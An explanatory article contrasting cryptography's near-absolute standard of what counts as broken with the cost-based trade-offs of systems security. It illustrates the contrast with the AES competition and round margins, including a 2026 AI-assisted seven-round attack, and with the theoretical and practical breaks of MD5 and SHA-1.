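# Near-absolute standards for cryptographic primitives and trade-offs in systems security

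## What counts as broken in cryptography and in systems security

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret and authentic when an adversary can intercept or alter it. Systems security is the wider discipline of protecting computers, networks and the people who depend on them. It uses many tools from cryptography, but its practitioners judge failure very differently from cryptographers. Cryptographers apply a near-absolute standard, rejecting a cipher when someone finds an attack better than its designers promised, even if nobody could ever carry the attack out. Companies and governments, meanwhile, run computer systems with known flaws and accept the risk.

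### Primitives and systems

A cryptographic primitive is a small, general-purpose algorithm. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a "basic building block" for larger schemes. A customer who opens a bank's website relies on at least three. The bank's server first sends a certificate, a short file stating that a particular public key belongs to the bank's web address. A certificate authority, a company that browser makers trust to check such claims, has vouched for the file with a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the authority can produce. To make the signature, the authority uses a hash function to compute a fingerprint of the file, a few dozen bytes long, and signs that fingerprint. The browser and server then agree on a secret key, which a cipher uses to scramble everything they exchange so that someone tapping the line can't read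 it.

The system is all the software, hardware, configuration and people around those algorithms. In the bank's case, it includes the browser, the operating system, and the server and its settings. It also includes the authority's staff, who decide whether an applicant controls the address, and the bank's administrators, who hold the private key. If an administrator leaves a copy of that key on a laptop that gets stolen, the connection is no longer secure, even though the cipher, hash function and signature all still work. Schneier (1997) observed in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* that attackers rarely succeed through the mathematics, because other parts of a system are easier to break. For example, a bug in the random-number generator of Netscape, whose browser led the market in the mid-1990s, was enough to defeat its encryption.

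### Security level, break, round and margin

The security level of a primitive is the amount of work the best known attack needs, measured in bits. A level of S bits means roughly 2^S basic operations, according to the glossary entry for NIST's *security strength*. An attacker can always try every key in turn (exhaustive search, or brute force), so a cipher with an n-bit key offers at most n bits of security. NIST currently recognises levels from 112 to 256 bits and no longer accepts 80.

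In cryptography, a break is any attack that beats the claimed security level. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Schneier gives the example of a cipher that takes 2^128 encryptions to break by exhaustive search. An attack that takes 2^110 encryptions would count as a break, even if it needed absurd resources, such as 2^56 blocks of text encrypted under the same key or 2^80 units of storage. Schneier calls such a result a "certificational weakness", meaning evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised.

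Most ciphers and hash functions repeat one simple scrambling step many times, and each repetition is called a round. Extra rounds make the link between input and output harder to trace but slow the algorithm. Researchers usually begin by attacking a weakened version, such as eight of the sixteen rounds of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher from the 1970s. Schneier reports that most breaks start this way and reach the full cipher later, sometimes after years. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) defines the security margin as the gap between the highest number of rounds that attacks have reached and the number the designers specified. If the best attack on a 16-round cipher gets through nine rounds, the margin is seven. Operators of a web server have no comparable measure, because they cannot run the server at half strength to see how close attackers have come to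 breaking it.

An attack can count as a break even if nobody could carry it out in practice. One reason is that nobody can tell by inspecting a cipher that it has no shortcut. Confidence in it comes from years of failed attacks, and a partial success weakens that confidence. Another reason is the adage, popularized by Schneier, that attacks always get better and never get worse.

Aumasson, who co-designed the hash function BLAKE2, thinks cryptographers carry this too far. Performing 2^200 operations is no less impossible than performing 2^256, so an attack on a 256-bit cipher that needs 2^234 steps is, on this view, a statement about numbers and has little to do with security. Step counts can also mislead. An attack on a 128-bit key that takes 2^100 steps looks better than exhaustive search, but if it also needs 2^99 units of memory, the comparison falls apart: an attacker with only 2^28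 processors could finish an exhaustive search in the same time. Aumasson would replace the single word "broken" with four grades:

- analyzed, when an attack exploits the cipher's structure but does no better than a generic search;
- attacked, when it does better on paper and remains impossible, such as 2^220 steps against a 256-bit key;
- wounded, at around 2^100 steps, where further progress could make it practical;
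- broken, at around 2^80 steps, within reach now or soon.

Only the last two grades on Aumasson's scale would give users a reason to act. Some users already act without a practical threat. When researchers cut their estimate for BN256, an elliptic curve used in some advanced public-key schemes, from 128 bits of security to about 100, the network company Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency project Zcash moved to a stronger curve, while acknowledging that the risk was not practical. BN256 would count as wounded on Aumasson's scale, which might permit the same decision. The disagreement is over attacks much further from practice, which still count as failures under the near-absolute standard but give users no reason to act in Aumasson's view.

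### What one more bit costs

Against exhaustive search, the defender of a good cipher has an enormous advantage, and the arithmetic is short. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values. One more bit gives 2^(n+1), which is twice as many, so the attacker's work doubles. Going from 128 to 256 bits multiplies it by

2^256 / 2^128 = 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

An attacker with ten billion processor cores, each testing ten billion keys a second, would need about 108 billion years to try every 128-bit key and 3.4 × 10^38 times as long to try every 256-bit key. The longer key increases the defender's work only slightly, from 10 rounds to 14 in AES, today's standard cipher.

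Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated the cost of finding a key by brute force at a time when US export rules generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys. They calculated that an attacker with $10,000 of programmable chips would find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes on average and a 56-bit DES key in a year and a half. With $300,000 of custom chips, the times fell to 0.18 seconds and three hours. In both cases, the 16 extra bits multiply the search by 2^16, or 65,536. Doubling the hardware halves the search time, which offsets only one bit of key length. If computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, twenty years of progress offset about 14 bits. Blaze and colleagues judged 75 bits adequate at the time, added 14 for the next twenty years, and recommended at least 90.

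They also noticed that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so designers rarely have reason to match the strength of encryption to the sensitivity of the data. The simplest and cheapest course is to give every message the protection the most sensitive one needs.

This assumes that the attacker has no shortcut. Cryptographers consider that assumption rash, as Blaze and colleagues warned. A longer key doesn't protect against an attack that avoids searching for the key, so careful designers also use more computation to scramble the data. Triple-DES, for example, applies DES three times with three different keys.

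### Worst cases and expected losses

Before cryptographers can say whether an attack succeeds, they must specify the adversary's access, power and goal, which *Formal Models for Cryptography* sets out as the basis of any security model. In a ciphertext-only attack, the adversary only intercepts encrypted messages. In a known-plaintext attack, as the course text *Computer Security/Lecture Notes* explains, the adversary also has matching pairs of original and encrypted text but cannot choose them. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary picks messages and receives their encryptions. Cryptographers expect a modern cipher to withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, which are much harder to resist. They also assume that the adversary knows the whole design and lacks only the key, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883.

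A game makes the requirement exact. A referee secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the referee answers the adversary's queries with the cipher under a random key. On tails, the referee answers with a scrambling rule chosen at random from all possible ones. The adversary submits any inputs it likes, studies the outputs, and guesses which it has met. Its advantage is

| Pr(guess "cipher" when it is the cipher) − Pr(guess "cipher" when it is random) |.

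If an adversary can gain a substantial advantage with much less work than exhaustive search, the cipher has failed. The security game deliberately leaves out who the adversary is, what they stand to gain and whether the police might catch them, so that a cipher that passes will be safe in uses its designers never imagined. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, drew a general rule from this tradition in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018). He urged defenders to build around a clear definition of the adversary's goals and capabilities instead of trying to stop particular attacks. Otherwise an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, will usually get round it.

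Systems practice starts from the facts that the game omits. In the classic account, *Computer Security in the Real World* (2000), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, compared computers with houses and shops. A front-door lock discourages casual intrusion but does not stop a determined burglar, and courts punish enough burglars to make burglary unattractive. Banks can protect belongings almost perfectly with steel, concrete, time locks and multiple keys, but safe deposit boxes are expensive and inconvenient, so people put very little in them.

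Lampson's rule is to compare the price of protection with the expected loss, found by multiplying the chance of a break-in by what it would cost to recover. His slides for a talk of the same title shorten this to "Security is expensive—buy only what you need." Suppose a break-in would cost a shop $200,000 to put right and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, so a defence that costs $10,000 a year is a bad purchase even if it never fails.

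Blaze and colleagues told everyone to buy the maximum protection, which seems to contradict this, but the difference is mostly one of price. By Lampson's own calculation, people should also buy a great deal of extra protection when it costs almost nothing. Lampson accepted that cryptography can be nearly perfect but thought its success had misled people about computers. Secure systems are complicated, and security gets in the way of other things people want, such as new features and easy access.

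The complexity matters because of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must all work correctly for its security to hold. On a Unix machine with ordinary file permissions, this base includes the hardware, the core of the operating system, and every program that can change a system directory. For perfect security, each part would need an exact specification of what it must and must not do, strong enough to enforce the security policy, and would have to meet that specification. The most rigorous way to show that a program meets its specification is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that holds under stated assumptions. Lampson wrote in 2000 that such assurance "has seldom been attempted". Software with thousands of bugs can satisfy its users for years because ordinary use reaches few of its possible states, but attackers look for the others.

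Lampson's method has its own weakness because someone has to supply the probabilities. Lampson acknowledged that there was no accurate data on the cost of failures, since victims hide their losses and security vendors exaggerate them. He inferred from customers' reluctance to pay for security that poor security was not costing them much. That inference is fragile because losses from computer attacks can be far more concentrated than losses from burglary. Burglars rob houses one at a time, but Lampson himself noted that a single attacker could destroy the data on millions of computers at once. A decade without such an attack is little evidence about the risk of one. In a later revision of the essay, Lampson noted that virus attacks had increased and that people were buying more protection, though the changes had not been dramatic.

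### How much attack success each field accepts

*Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (Evans, Xu and Qi, 2017), a workshop talk about attacks on machine-learning models, reduced the contrast to one number per field, the probability that an attack by random guessing succeeds. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google, borrowed the comparison in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* and added the point at which researchers in each field consider something broken. He was explaining why research on robust models did not yet resemble the cryptography of the 1990s.

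| Field | Attack success, Evans and colleagues | Attack success, Carlini | Broken if success reaches, Carlini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Systems security | 2^-32 | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning under attack | 2^-11 and 2^-6 | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

A probability of 2^-32 is about one in 4.3 billion, 2^-6 is one in 64, and 2^0 is certainty. Carlini's thresholds for calling a defence broken are as informative as the starting figures. A cryptographer objects if the attacker's chance of success doubles, even when it remains extremely small. In Carlini's scheme, a systems engineer tolerates up to a 4,096-fold increase before calling the defence broken. In machine learning, a defence that fails half the time is still considered unbroken.

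These figures are illustrations from talks, not measurements. The cryptographic figure is the chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first attempt. The systems figure has no comparable basis in records of real break-ins and may be too optimistic. Aumasson puts the probability that a reader's own device contains a remotely exploitable flaw close to 1, and remarks that companies proud of their 256-bit keys often run systems that an attacker could break into with about 2^5 units of effort. Evans and colleagues also listed proofs as "required" in cryptography, "common" in systems security and "rare" in machine learning. The "required" label needs qualifying, because although cryptographers prove that many protocols are secure if their primitives are, they have no proof that a cipher such as AES will resist every future attack.

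### Five questions

Five questions, put to any component, help to show which of the two standards it can meet.

1. Can anyone state exactly what failure would be? For a cipher, the coin-toss game does so. For a bank's website, failure depends on what the bank, its customers and the law expect, and no document contains all of that. Learned models raise a special difficulty, which Evans pointed out in the talk *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy*: people who could say precisely what a model should do would not need machine learning to do it.

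2. How large is it? The description of a cipher fills a few dozen pages, and many experts can study all of it. A browser runs to millions of lines, and no single person understands the whole.

3. What does extra margin cost the defender, and what does it cost the attacker? With cipher keys, a small expense on one side can multiply the work on the other beyond any budget. An extra guard or audit seldom has that effect, and it may slow down everyone's work.

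4. How many users share the cost? One long study of a cipher serves everybody who adopts it, while a review of one bank's settings serves that bank. Wide use also attracts richer attackers. Blaze and colleagues thought that a $300 million key-search machine would be hard to justify against a single target but entirely appropriate against a cipher as popular as DES.

5. Can its users replace it when it fails? An administrator can often patch a server within days and restore lost files from a backup. A cipher may be built into products for decades, and replacing it does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

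## AES: choosing a cipher with margin to spare

In January 1997, NIST announced that it would replace DES, whose 56-bit key was about to become vulnerable to exhaustive search. Later that year, volunteers pooling thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days. In 1998, a purpose-built machine called Deep Crack found one in 56 hours. The replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), had to last about 30 years and run on machines that nobody had designed yet. NIST therefore had to decide how much speed to give up for extra strength.

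### An open competition

Smid, who led the work at NIST, explains in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) why the agency did not issue its own design. In 1993, the US government had promoted SKIPJACK, a classified cipher inside a chip that let officials with a court order recover the key. Outsiders could not examine the cipher, and a favourable review by five invited experts persuaded few critics. A year later, Matt Blaze found a flaw in the key-recovery scheme. For AES, NIST invited anyone to submit a cipher, published the entries and asked the world's cryptographers to attack them. It had no money to pay for this work, so it relied on the honour of winning and the chance to publish attacks to attract participants.

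NIST received 21 submissions, 15 of them complete. Every entry had to encrypt blocks of 128 bits with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Critics had complained about the length of the DES key for twenty years, so NIST let participants at an open workshop discuss the new lengths before it fixed them. By March 1999, when 180 people met in Rome to compare results, researchers had claimed attacks on five entries. On a feedback form, one attendee wanted the cipher LOKI97 to go forward and 86 wanted it dropped. For Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, the count was 77 to 1 in favour. NIST named five finalists that August, chose Rijndael in October 2000 and approved the finished standard at the end of 2001.

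The agency's selection team explained its choice in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, by Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001). Security came first, while cost, which included speed, memory and licensing, shared second place with practical qualities such as simplicity and flexibility. The team considered scoring each cipher numerically but dropped the idea because nobody could agree on the weights.

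### What a round does

Rijndael treats a block of 16 bytes as a grid with four rows and four columns. It first combines the grid with key material, and then each round applies four steps:

1. Replace every byte with another, using a fixed table of 256 entries called the S-box.
2. Shift the second row by one byte, the third by two and the fourth by three.
3. Mix the four bytes of each column, so that each new byte depends on all four old ones.
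4. Combine the grid with 16 more bytes derived from the key, flipping each bit of the grid where the key material has a 1.

The last round omits the column mixing. Without the S-box, the cipher would be linear, and an attacker could recover the key by solving linear equations. But the S-box works on one byte at a time, so the cipher also needs the shifting and mixing to spread each change across the block. If two inputs differ in one byte, their grids differ in four bytes after one round and usually in all 16 after two.

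When Nechvatal and colleagues ran statistical tests on shortened versions of Rijndael, the output already looked random after three rounds. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. The other seven protect against attackers who know how the cipher works and can look for patterns that a general-purpose test would miss.

### Margin against speed

By 2000, nobody had reported an attack on the full version of any finalist. Researchers had attacked shortened versions of all five, which gave NIST a rough measure of the security margin.

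| Finalist | Rounds | Most rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's view of the margin | Software speed group (I is fastest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 7 | adequate | I |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | adequate | I |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | high | II |
| MARS | 32 | 21 | high | II |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | high | III |

Serpent had more than three and a half times as many rounds as anyone could attack, while Rijndael had less than one and a half times as many. Nechvatal and colleagues used these counts only as a first approximation. A simple cipher gets more study, so it can look weaker than a complicated one that few people have examined. Rounds also differ in how much data they alter, and Twofish needs two to alter as much as Rijndael does in one. The seven-round attack on Rijndael required the encryptions of nearly every possible block. The team conceded that estimating the strength of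 any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork".

Speed was easier to measure. Encryption time is roughly proportional to the number of rounds, and Serpent was generally the slowest finalist in software. On one 8-bit processor, it needed 126,074 clock cycles for work that took Rijndael 9,464. On a 32-bit smart-card chip, Serpent needed 15,687 cycles and Rijndael 7,086. Serpent did much better in dedicated hardware, where it was the fastest finalist in some designs, but Rijndael performed well almost everywhere and needed little memory.

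NIST thus passed over the cipher with the largest security margin. It judged all five finalists secure enough and chose the best all-round performer. It was weighing security against performance, much as Lampson recommended weighing security against cost in ordinary systems. But NIST made the choice once for every later user, and no known attack could break any of the finalists.

Some competitors also wanted a larger security margin. At the last conference, in April 2000, panellists from the five finalist teams each named the rival cipher they would favour. Rijmen chose RC6. Smid recalls that the other four chose Rijndael, provided it had at least 18 rounds. NIST kept Rijndael at ten rounds. Commenters disagreed about how many rounds to add and to which ciphers, and any change would have meant repeating or estimating much of the performance testing.

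NIST also declined to name a backup cipher. Vendors expected customers to demand both ciphers, which would raise the cost of every product, and nobody could know whether a future attack on Rijndael would also work against the runner-up. Triple-DES and other ciphers already in use would provide some backup if Rijndael were broken.

In *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein (2024), who designed the rival cipher ChaCha, describes a weakness in AES software that counting rounds did not reveal. Much of this software keeps the S-box in memory, and the time to fetch an entry can vary with its position, which depends on the key. An attacker who measures these delays may be able to work out the key. The AES process had treated table lookups as safe from such timing attacks, which Bernstein calls a mistake that still causes security problems. Eight more rounds would not have prevented the leak, because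 it comes from the program and the processor.

### The price of extra rounds

With a 256-bit key, AES runs 14 rounds instead of 10, which takes 40 percent more computation. The 18 rounds that the rival designers wanted would have taken 80 percent more than 10 rounds.

Hardware has since made these percentages hard to notice. Intel, AMD and other manufacturers build AES instructions into their processors, and on common chips one instruction performs a whole round. A processor core that runs at 3 GHz and starts one such instruction per clock cycle can encrypt at most

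3 × 10^9 × 16 / 10 = 4.8 × 10^9 bytes per second

with AES-128, and about 3.4 × 10^9 with AES-256, as long as it can work on several blocks at once. A 5-gigabyte film takes about one second with the shorter key and one and a half with the longer. Newer processors that apply one instruction to several blocks are faster still.

AES is much slower on cheap devices without these instructions. Android began to require storage encryption in 2015 but exempted devices on which AES ran at 50 megabytes per second or less. Bernstein cites Google's measurements on the ARM Cortex-A7, a processor found in more than a billion smartphones, where AES with a 256-bit key ran at only 20 megabytes per second. In 2019, Google introduced Adiantum, a scheme built on a 12-round version of ChaCha, which reached 112 megabytes per second on the same chip. For four years, manufacturers could sell such phones with unencrypted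 storage because the standard cipher was too slow. A slow cipher harms security when people respond by not encrypting. Cutting AES-256 from 14 rounds to 10 would have raised its speed only to about 28 megabytes per second, still below Android's threshold.

### One design, many users

The competition also cost money. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018), a study published by NIST, tried to measure the return. It surveyed organisations that make, integrate or use encryption products and estimated the costs each had avoided because of the AES programme. Of the 169 respondents, 74 supplied the figures needed to calculate benefits directly. The researchers extrapolated from these to all 169, and then to every sector of the US economy with at least ten respondents.

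| Whose benefits | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| 74 organisations with usable figures | 29 to 1 | $844.5 million, valued as of 1996 |
| All 169 respondents | 70 to 1 | $8.8 billion, valued as of 2017 |
| Whole sectors | 1,976 to 1 | $250 billion, valued as of 2017 |

The study's estimate of $127 million for NIST's costs is a 2017 value, well above what the agency spent. The figures in the top row imply a cost of about $31 million as of 1996, which grows to about $127 million over 21 years at 7 percent a year, the government's standard rate for judging investments.

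The 29-to-1 ratio is the most credible of the three because it compares the programme's whole cost with the savings of only 74 organisations. The largest ratio holds only if as few as ten respondents can represent a sector such as agriculture or construction. NIST nevertheless put the $250 billion figure in the headline of its announcement and called it a minimum.

In *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019), Schneier, who had helped design Twofish, questioned the estimate. He argued that without AES, cryptographers would have produced other alternatives to triple-DES and people would have adopted them. The competition supports this objection, because four other finalists were ready and NIST thought that any of them could have served. If one of them had become the common cipher without the programme, many of the savings would still have followed. Schneier still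 agreed that the benefits of a standard cipher everyone trusts exceed its cost by orders of magnitude.

The cost estimate is also incomplete, because it covers NIST's costs but omits the unpaid work of the design teams and of the researchers who attacked their ciphers. But even a much higher cost would be small per device. Spread over a billion devices, $127 million is about 13 cents each. Ten times that cost would be $1.27 each, or half as much with two billion devices. By 2021, NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,770 implementations of AES, all relying on the same design and the same published attempts to break it.

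### Twenty-five years of attacks

Attacks on AES-128 that exploit its structure with a single secret key reached seven rounds in 2000, and the best such attacks in July 2026 still reached only seven. The seven-round attacks do now take about a billion times fewer operations. The one known in 2000 took 2^120. An attack published in 2010 took 2^116, one in 2013 took 2^99 with 2^105 chosen plaintexts, and one in 2026 took about 2^90.

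Two other results reach the full cipher. In 2009, researchers found an attack on AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 operations, far fewer than the 2^256 its key length suggests. It works only if the victim encrypts data under four keys related in a way the attacker has chosen. Properly designed systems pick keys at random, so this should not happen. Schneier responded that year by proposing 16, 20 and 28 rounds for 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys, to avoid revising the standard again and again.

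The other result, from 2011, is an attack that needs only one key. It recovers an AES-128 key in 2^126.18 operations, whereas trying every key takes 2^128. This is a break by the strict definition, yet AES stayed in use. The attack is about 3.5 times faster in theory, but it needs 2^88 pairs of original and encrypted blocks, and Aumasson judges that it would actually take more resources than exhaustive search. Other researchers have extended the method to every cipher made of repeated rounds, so it isn't evidence of a particular defect in AES. Cryptographers tolerated a shortcut that amounts to a slightly more efficient exhaustive search, and in this sense their standard is only near-absolute.

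### The seven-round attack of July 2026

Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found the latest improvement, a faster attack on seven-round AES-128. Nasr and Carlini, two of the company's researchers, give the details in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*.

The attack refines a method from 2008. The attacker obtains the encryptions of 256 messages that, at one point inside the cipher, differ only in a single byte, which takes every possible value. Four rounds later, one byte from each message gives a list of 256 values. There are 2^2048 conceivable lists, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, and later refinements cut the number much further. The attacker can therefore compute the possible lists in advance and store them in a table. To attack seven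 rounds, the attacker guesses enough key bytes to undo the outer rounds, computes the resulting list and looks it up. A wrong guess will almost never produce a list in the table.

Each key byte the attacker can avoid guessing divides the number of guesses by 256. In 2010, researchers noticed that one unknown byte only changes the order of the list, so they recorded how often each value occurs rather than the order and no longer had to guess that byte. Claude found a way to avoid guessing another byte, which affects the list through the S-box. Rijndael's designers built the S-box from a simple algebraic formula, and because of that formula, certain combinations of the values in the list are the same whatever the byte is. The attacker can store and look up those combinations instead of the list, a technique Claude named a Möbius bridge.

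At first, calculating the combinations took as much work as it saved. Further shortcuts reduced the lookups needed for each table entry from about 2^19 to about 2^8.6. The whole attack now takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, depending on how one counts them, making it roughly 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 version.

The attack puts no user of AES at risk. Full AES-128 has three more rounds than the attack can break. Even against seven rounds, the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages under one key. A billion of the 3 GHz cores described above would need about three million years just to produce those encryptions, and the new technique does not reduce the number required.

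Nobody can run the attack, so the speedup is calculated rather than measured, and Nasr and Carlini had to check it in pieces. They used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove that wrong guesses will rarely match the table. They also ran the complete attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key and timed the basic steps of the old and new attacks. According to Anthropic, the model took a week and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

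Researchers count this as progress because a technique that works on seven rounds may later help against more, and because it shows which features of the design an attacker can use. The speedup is a modest improvement on an old attack, but the use of the S-box's algebra is more interesting. During the competition, one commenter had warned that the formula behind the S-box was suspiciously simple. NIST recorded the objection but knew of no attack that used the formula.

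The day after Anthropic's announcement, academic cryptographers Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*. They exploit the same part of the S-box to reduce the time and memory that the 2013 attack needs, and they say they were surprised that nobody had tried this in attacks of this kind. They conclude that full AES is not under threat.

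Less-studied ciphers may lose more of their security margin. Anthropic reports that the model also attacked 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^86 operations, while the new one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds. In both cases the remaining rounds still protect the full cipher. The same project's attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, was more damaging because it halved the scheme's effective key length.

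### Is the margin too large?

Aumasson thinks designers build in far more security margin than they need, a case *Too Much Crypto* made in January 2020 and repeated in a July 2026 revision. The original version reviewed two decades of attacks on four families of primitives and found that most had stopped well short of the full number of rounds. ChaCha has 20 rounds, and the best attack reached seven. It took 2^237.7 operations, down from 2^247 eight years earlier. The hash function SHA-3 has 24 rounds, and researchers had found collisions (pairs of inputs with the same fingerprint) for versions with five. Aumasson's own BLAKE2b has 12 rounds, and the best attack that works back from a fingerprint to a matching input reached fewer than three.

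Unlike most of his colleagues, Aumasson also argues that someone who breaks seven rounds out of ten has failed to break the cipher, even though they can publish the result as a success. Many such papers are good news for users because they show that skilled people have tried and got no further. Almost no one has ever broken into a real system by exploiting a modern cipher with too few rounds.

The 2020 version proposed these reductions:

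| Primitive | Standard rounds | Proposed rounds | Speed relative to the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| AES-192 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 times |
| AES-256 | 14 | 11 | 1.3 times |
| BLAKE2b | 12 | 8 | 1.5 times |
| BLAKE2s | 10 | 7 | 1.4 times |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | 2.5 times |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 | 2.4 times |

The speeds follow from the round counts. ChaCha would gain the most, running 150 percent faster, and AES-128 the least, at about 11 percent.

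The designers of SHA-3 have also tried cutting rounds. Their faster hash function KangarooTwelve uses 12 rounds instead of 24, which they consider a comfortable margin. Another of their designs, Kravatte, initially used six rounds, and four in some places. It was meant to offer 128 bits of security, but other cryptographers found several attacks that needed less work than that, including one with about 2^51 operations and 2^65 units of data. Aumasson doubts that such attacks should be called breaks, but they do show that experienced designers can misjudge how many rounds they can safely cut.

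The case for trimming also assumes that attacks will keep improving as slowly as they have so far. Claude's result weakens that assumption, because Claude took a week to improve a figure that had stood for 13 years. The attack still covers only seven rounds, so a nine-round AES-128 would have two rounds to spare. But the past record comes from a small number of human specialists and may be a poor guide to what many copies of a capable model will find.

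Having one round too few would also do far more harm than having one too many. An unnecessary round in AES-128 wastes a tenth of a computation that users' processors already perform at gigabytes per second, whereas a missing round may let eavesdroppers read every message they have stored. For AES, the small gain in speed is not worth that risk. Aumasson's argument is stronger for slow devices, where the alternative to a lighter cipher may be no encryption. Google had already accepted part of it in 2019, when it gave cheap phones a version of ChaCha with 12 rounds instead of 20.

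## MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-3: retiring a hash function before it fails in use

MD5 and SHA-1, the most widely used hash functions when NIST adopted AES, fared much worse than AES. Researchers broke both, first in theory and then in practice, but many organisations kept using them for years afterwards.

### Collisions and preimages

A hash function's fingerprint has a fixed length, n bits, but files can be of any length, so some files must share a fingerprint. Designers promise only that nobody can find such files. Preimage resistance means that nobody can find a file that produces a given fingerprint. Collision resistance means that nobody can find any two different files with the same fingerprint. Anyone can confirm a collision by running the function on both files.

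Finding a preimage by trial and error takes about 2^n attempts. Finding a collision takes only about 2^(n/2), because each new file can match any earlier one. Among k files there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^n.

Consider a toy function with 16-bit fingerprints, of which there are 65,536. An attacker who hashes 2^(16/2) = 256 files has

256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 pairs,

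about half the number of possible fingerprints. The chance of at least one match is about 39 percent. It passes 50 percent at 302 files and reaches 86 percent at 512. Matching one particular fingerprint would take about 65,536 attempts.

MD5 has 128-bit fingerprints, so it could offer at most 64 bits of security against collisions. SHA-1, with 160-bit fingerprints, could offer at most 80, and SHA-256 offers 128.

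Collisions threaten digital signatures because the signer signs only the fingerprint. An attacker can prepare two contracts with the same fingerprint, ask someone to sign the harmless one, and attach the signature to the other. But the attacker has to prepare both files, because a collision attack does not produce a match for a file that somebody else has already written.

In an ordinary collision attack, the attacker has little control over the parts of the two files that differ. A chosen-prefix collision is more dangerous because the attacker picks two different beginnings, such as those of certificates in two different names, and computes endings that give both files the same hash.

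### The attacks of 2004 and 2005

*SHA3* (Kelsey, 2013), a talk by a NIST cryptographer, recalled how confident the field had been. Ronald Rivest published MD4 in 1990 and, after other researchers attacked weakened versions, replaced it with the stronger MD5 in 1992. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed SHA-0 in 1993 and revised it as SHA-1 in 1995. By 2004, researchers knew of theoretical weaknesses in MD5 but thought SHA-1 was very strong. At that year's Crypto conference, the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang presented attacks on MD4, MD5, SHA-0 and several other hash functions. Within a year, Wang's team had an attack on SHA-1 that would take 2^69 operations instead of 2^80, about 2,000 times fewer.

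*SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) explains how the collision attack works. SHA-1 reads a message in blocks of 512 bits, and each block changes a 160-bit internal state over 80 steps. The attacker looks for two messages whose small differences mostly cancel during these steps. Earlier attackers approximated every step as linear, which ruled out some useful patterns of differences in the early steps. Wang's team dropped this approximation for the first 10 to 15 steps, which let them use the pattern that required the least computation for all the rest. A small difference remains after the first block, and a second block with the opposite differences removes it.

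Nobody could afford to run the attack in 2005, but SHA-1 would have counted as broken even on Aumasson's more lenient scale.

### SHA-1 from paper to practice

By 2013, researchers had cut the estimated work needed to find a SHA-1 collision to 2^61. Two years later, in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin attacked all 80 steps in ten days on 64 graphics processors. They could choose the starting state, which the real function fixes, so their attack did not yet give a collision for SHA-1 itself. They still urged the industry to reject a proposal to let certificate authorities issue SHA-1 certificates for another year. SecurityWeek reported that the authorities stopped issuing them on January 1, 2017.

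The following month, Stevens, Karpman and colleagues produced the first real collision, two different documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The attack took as much computation as 110 graphics processors can do in a year. Brute force would have needed 12 million processors for the same time. ComplexDiscovery's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* gives the cost as $110,000 at cloud prices.

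In 2020, Leurent and Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision. They ran 900 graphics processors for two months and paid $75,000, though they estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000 and an ordinary collision $11,000. To show the danger, they attacked PGP, an email encryption system whose users vouch for one another by signing each other's keys. They made two keys with matching fingerprints, one in the victim's name and one with the attacker's name and picture. If a third party signs the attacker's key, the attacker can move that signature to the key in the victim's name and impersonate the victim.

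NIST's policy statements and its transition plan show how official advice followed these results.

| Year | Best result against SHA-1 | NIST's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Collision attack on paper, 2^69 operations | |
| 2006 | | Stop using it for signatures as soon as practical; use SHA-2 for them after 2010 |
| 2011 | | Deprecated for new signatures |
| 2013 | Estimate cut to 2^61 | Forbidden for new signatures from the end of the year |
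| 2017 | First collision, about 2^63, $110,000 | |
| 2020 | Chosen-prefix collision, about 2^63.4, $75,000 | |
| 2022 | | Announces withdrawal from all applications |
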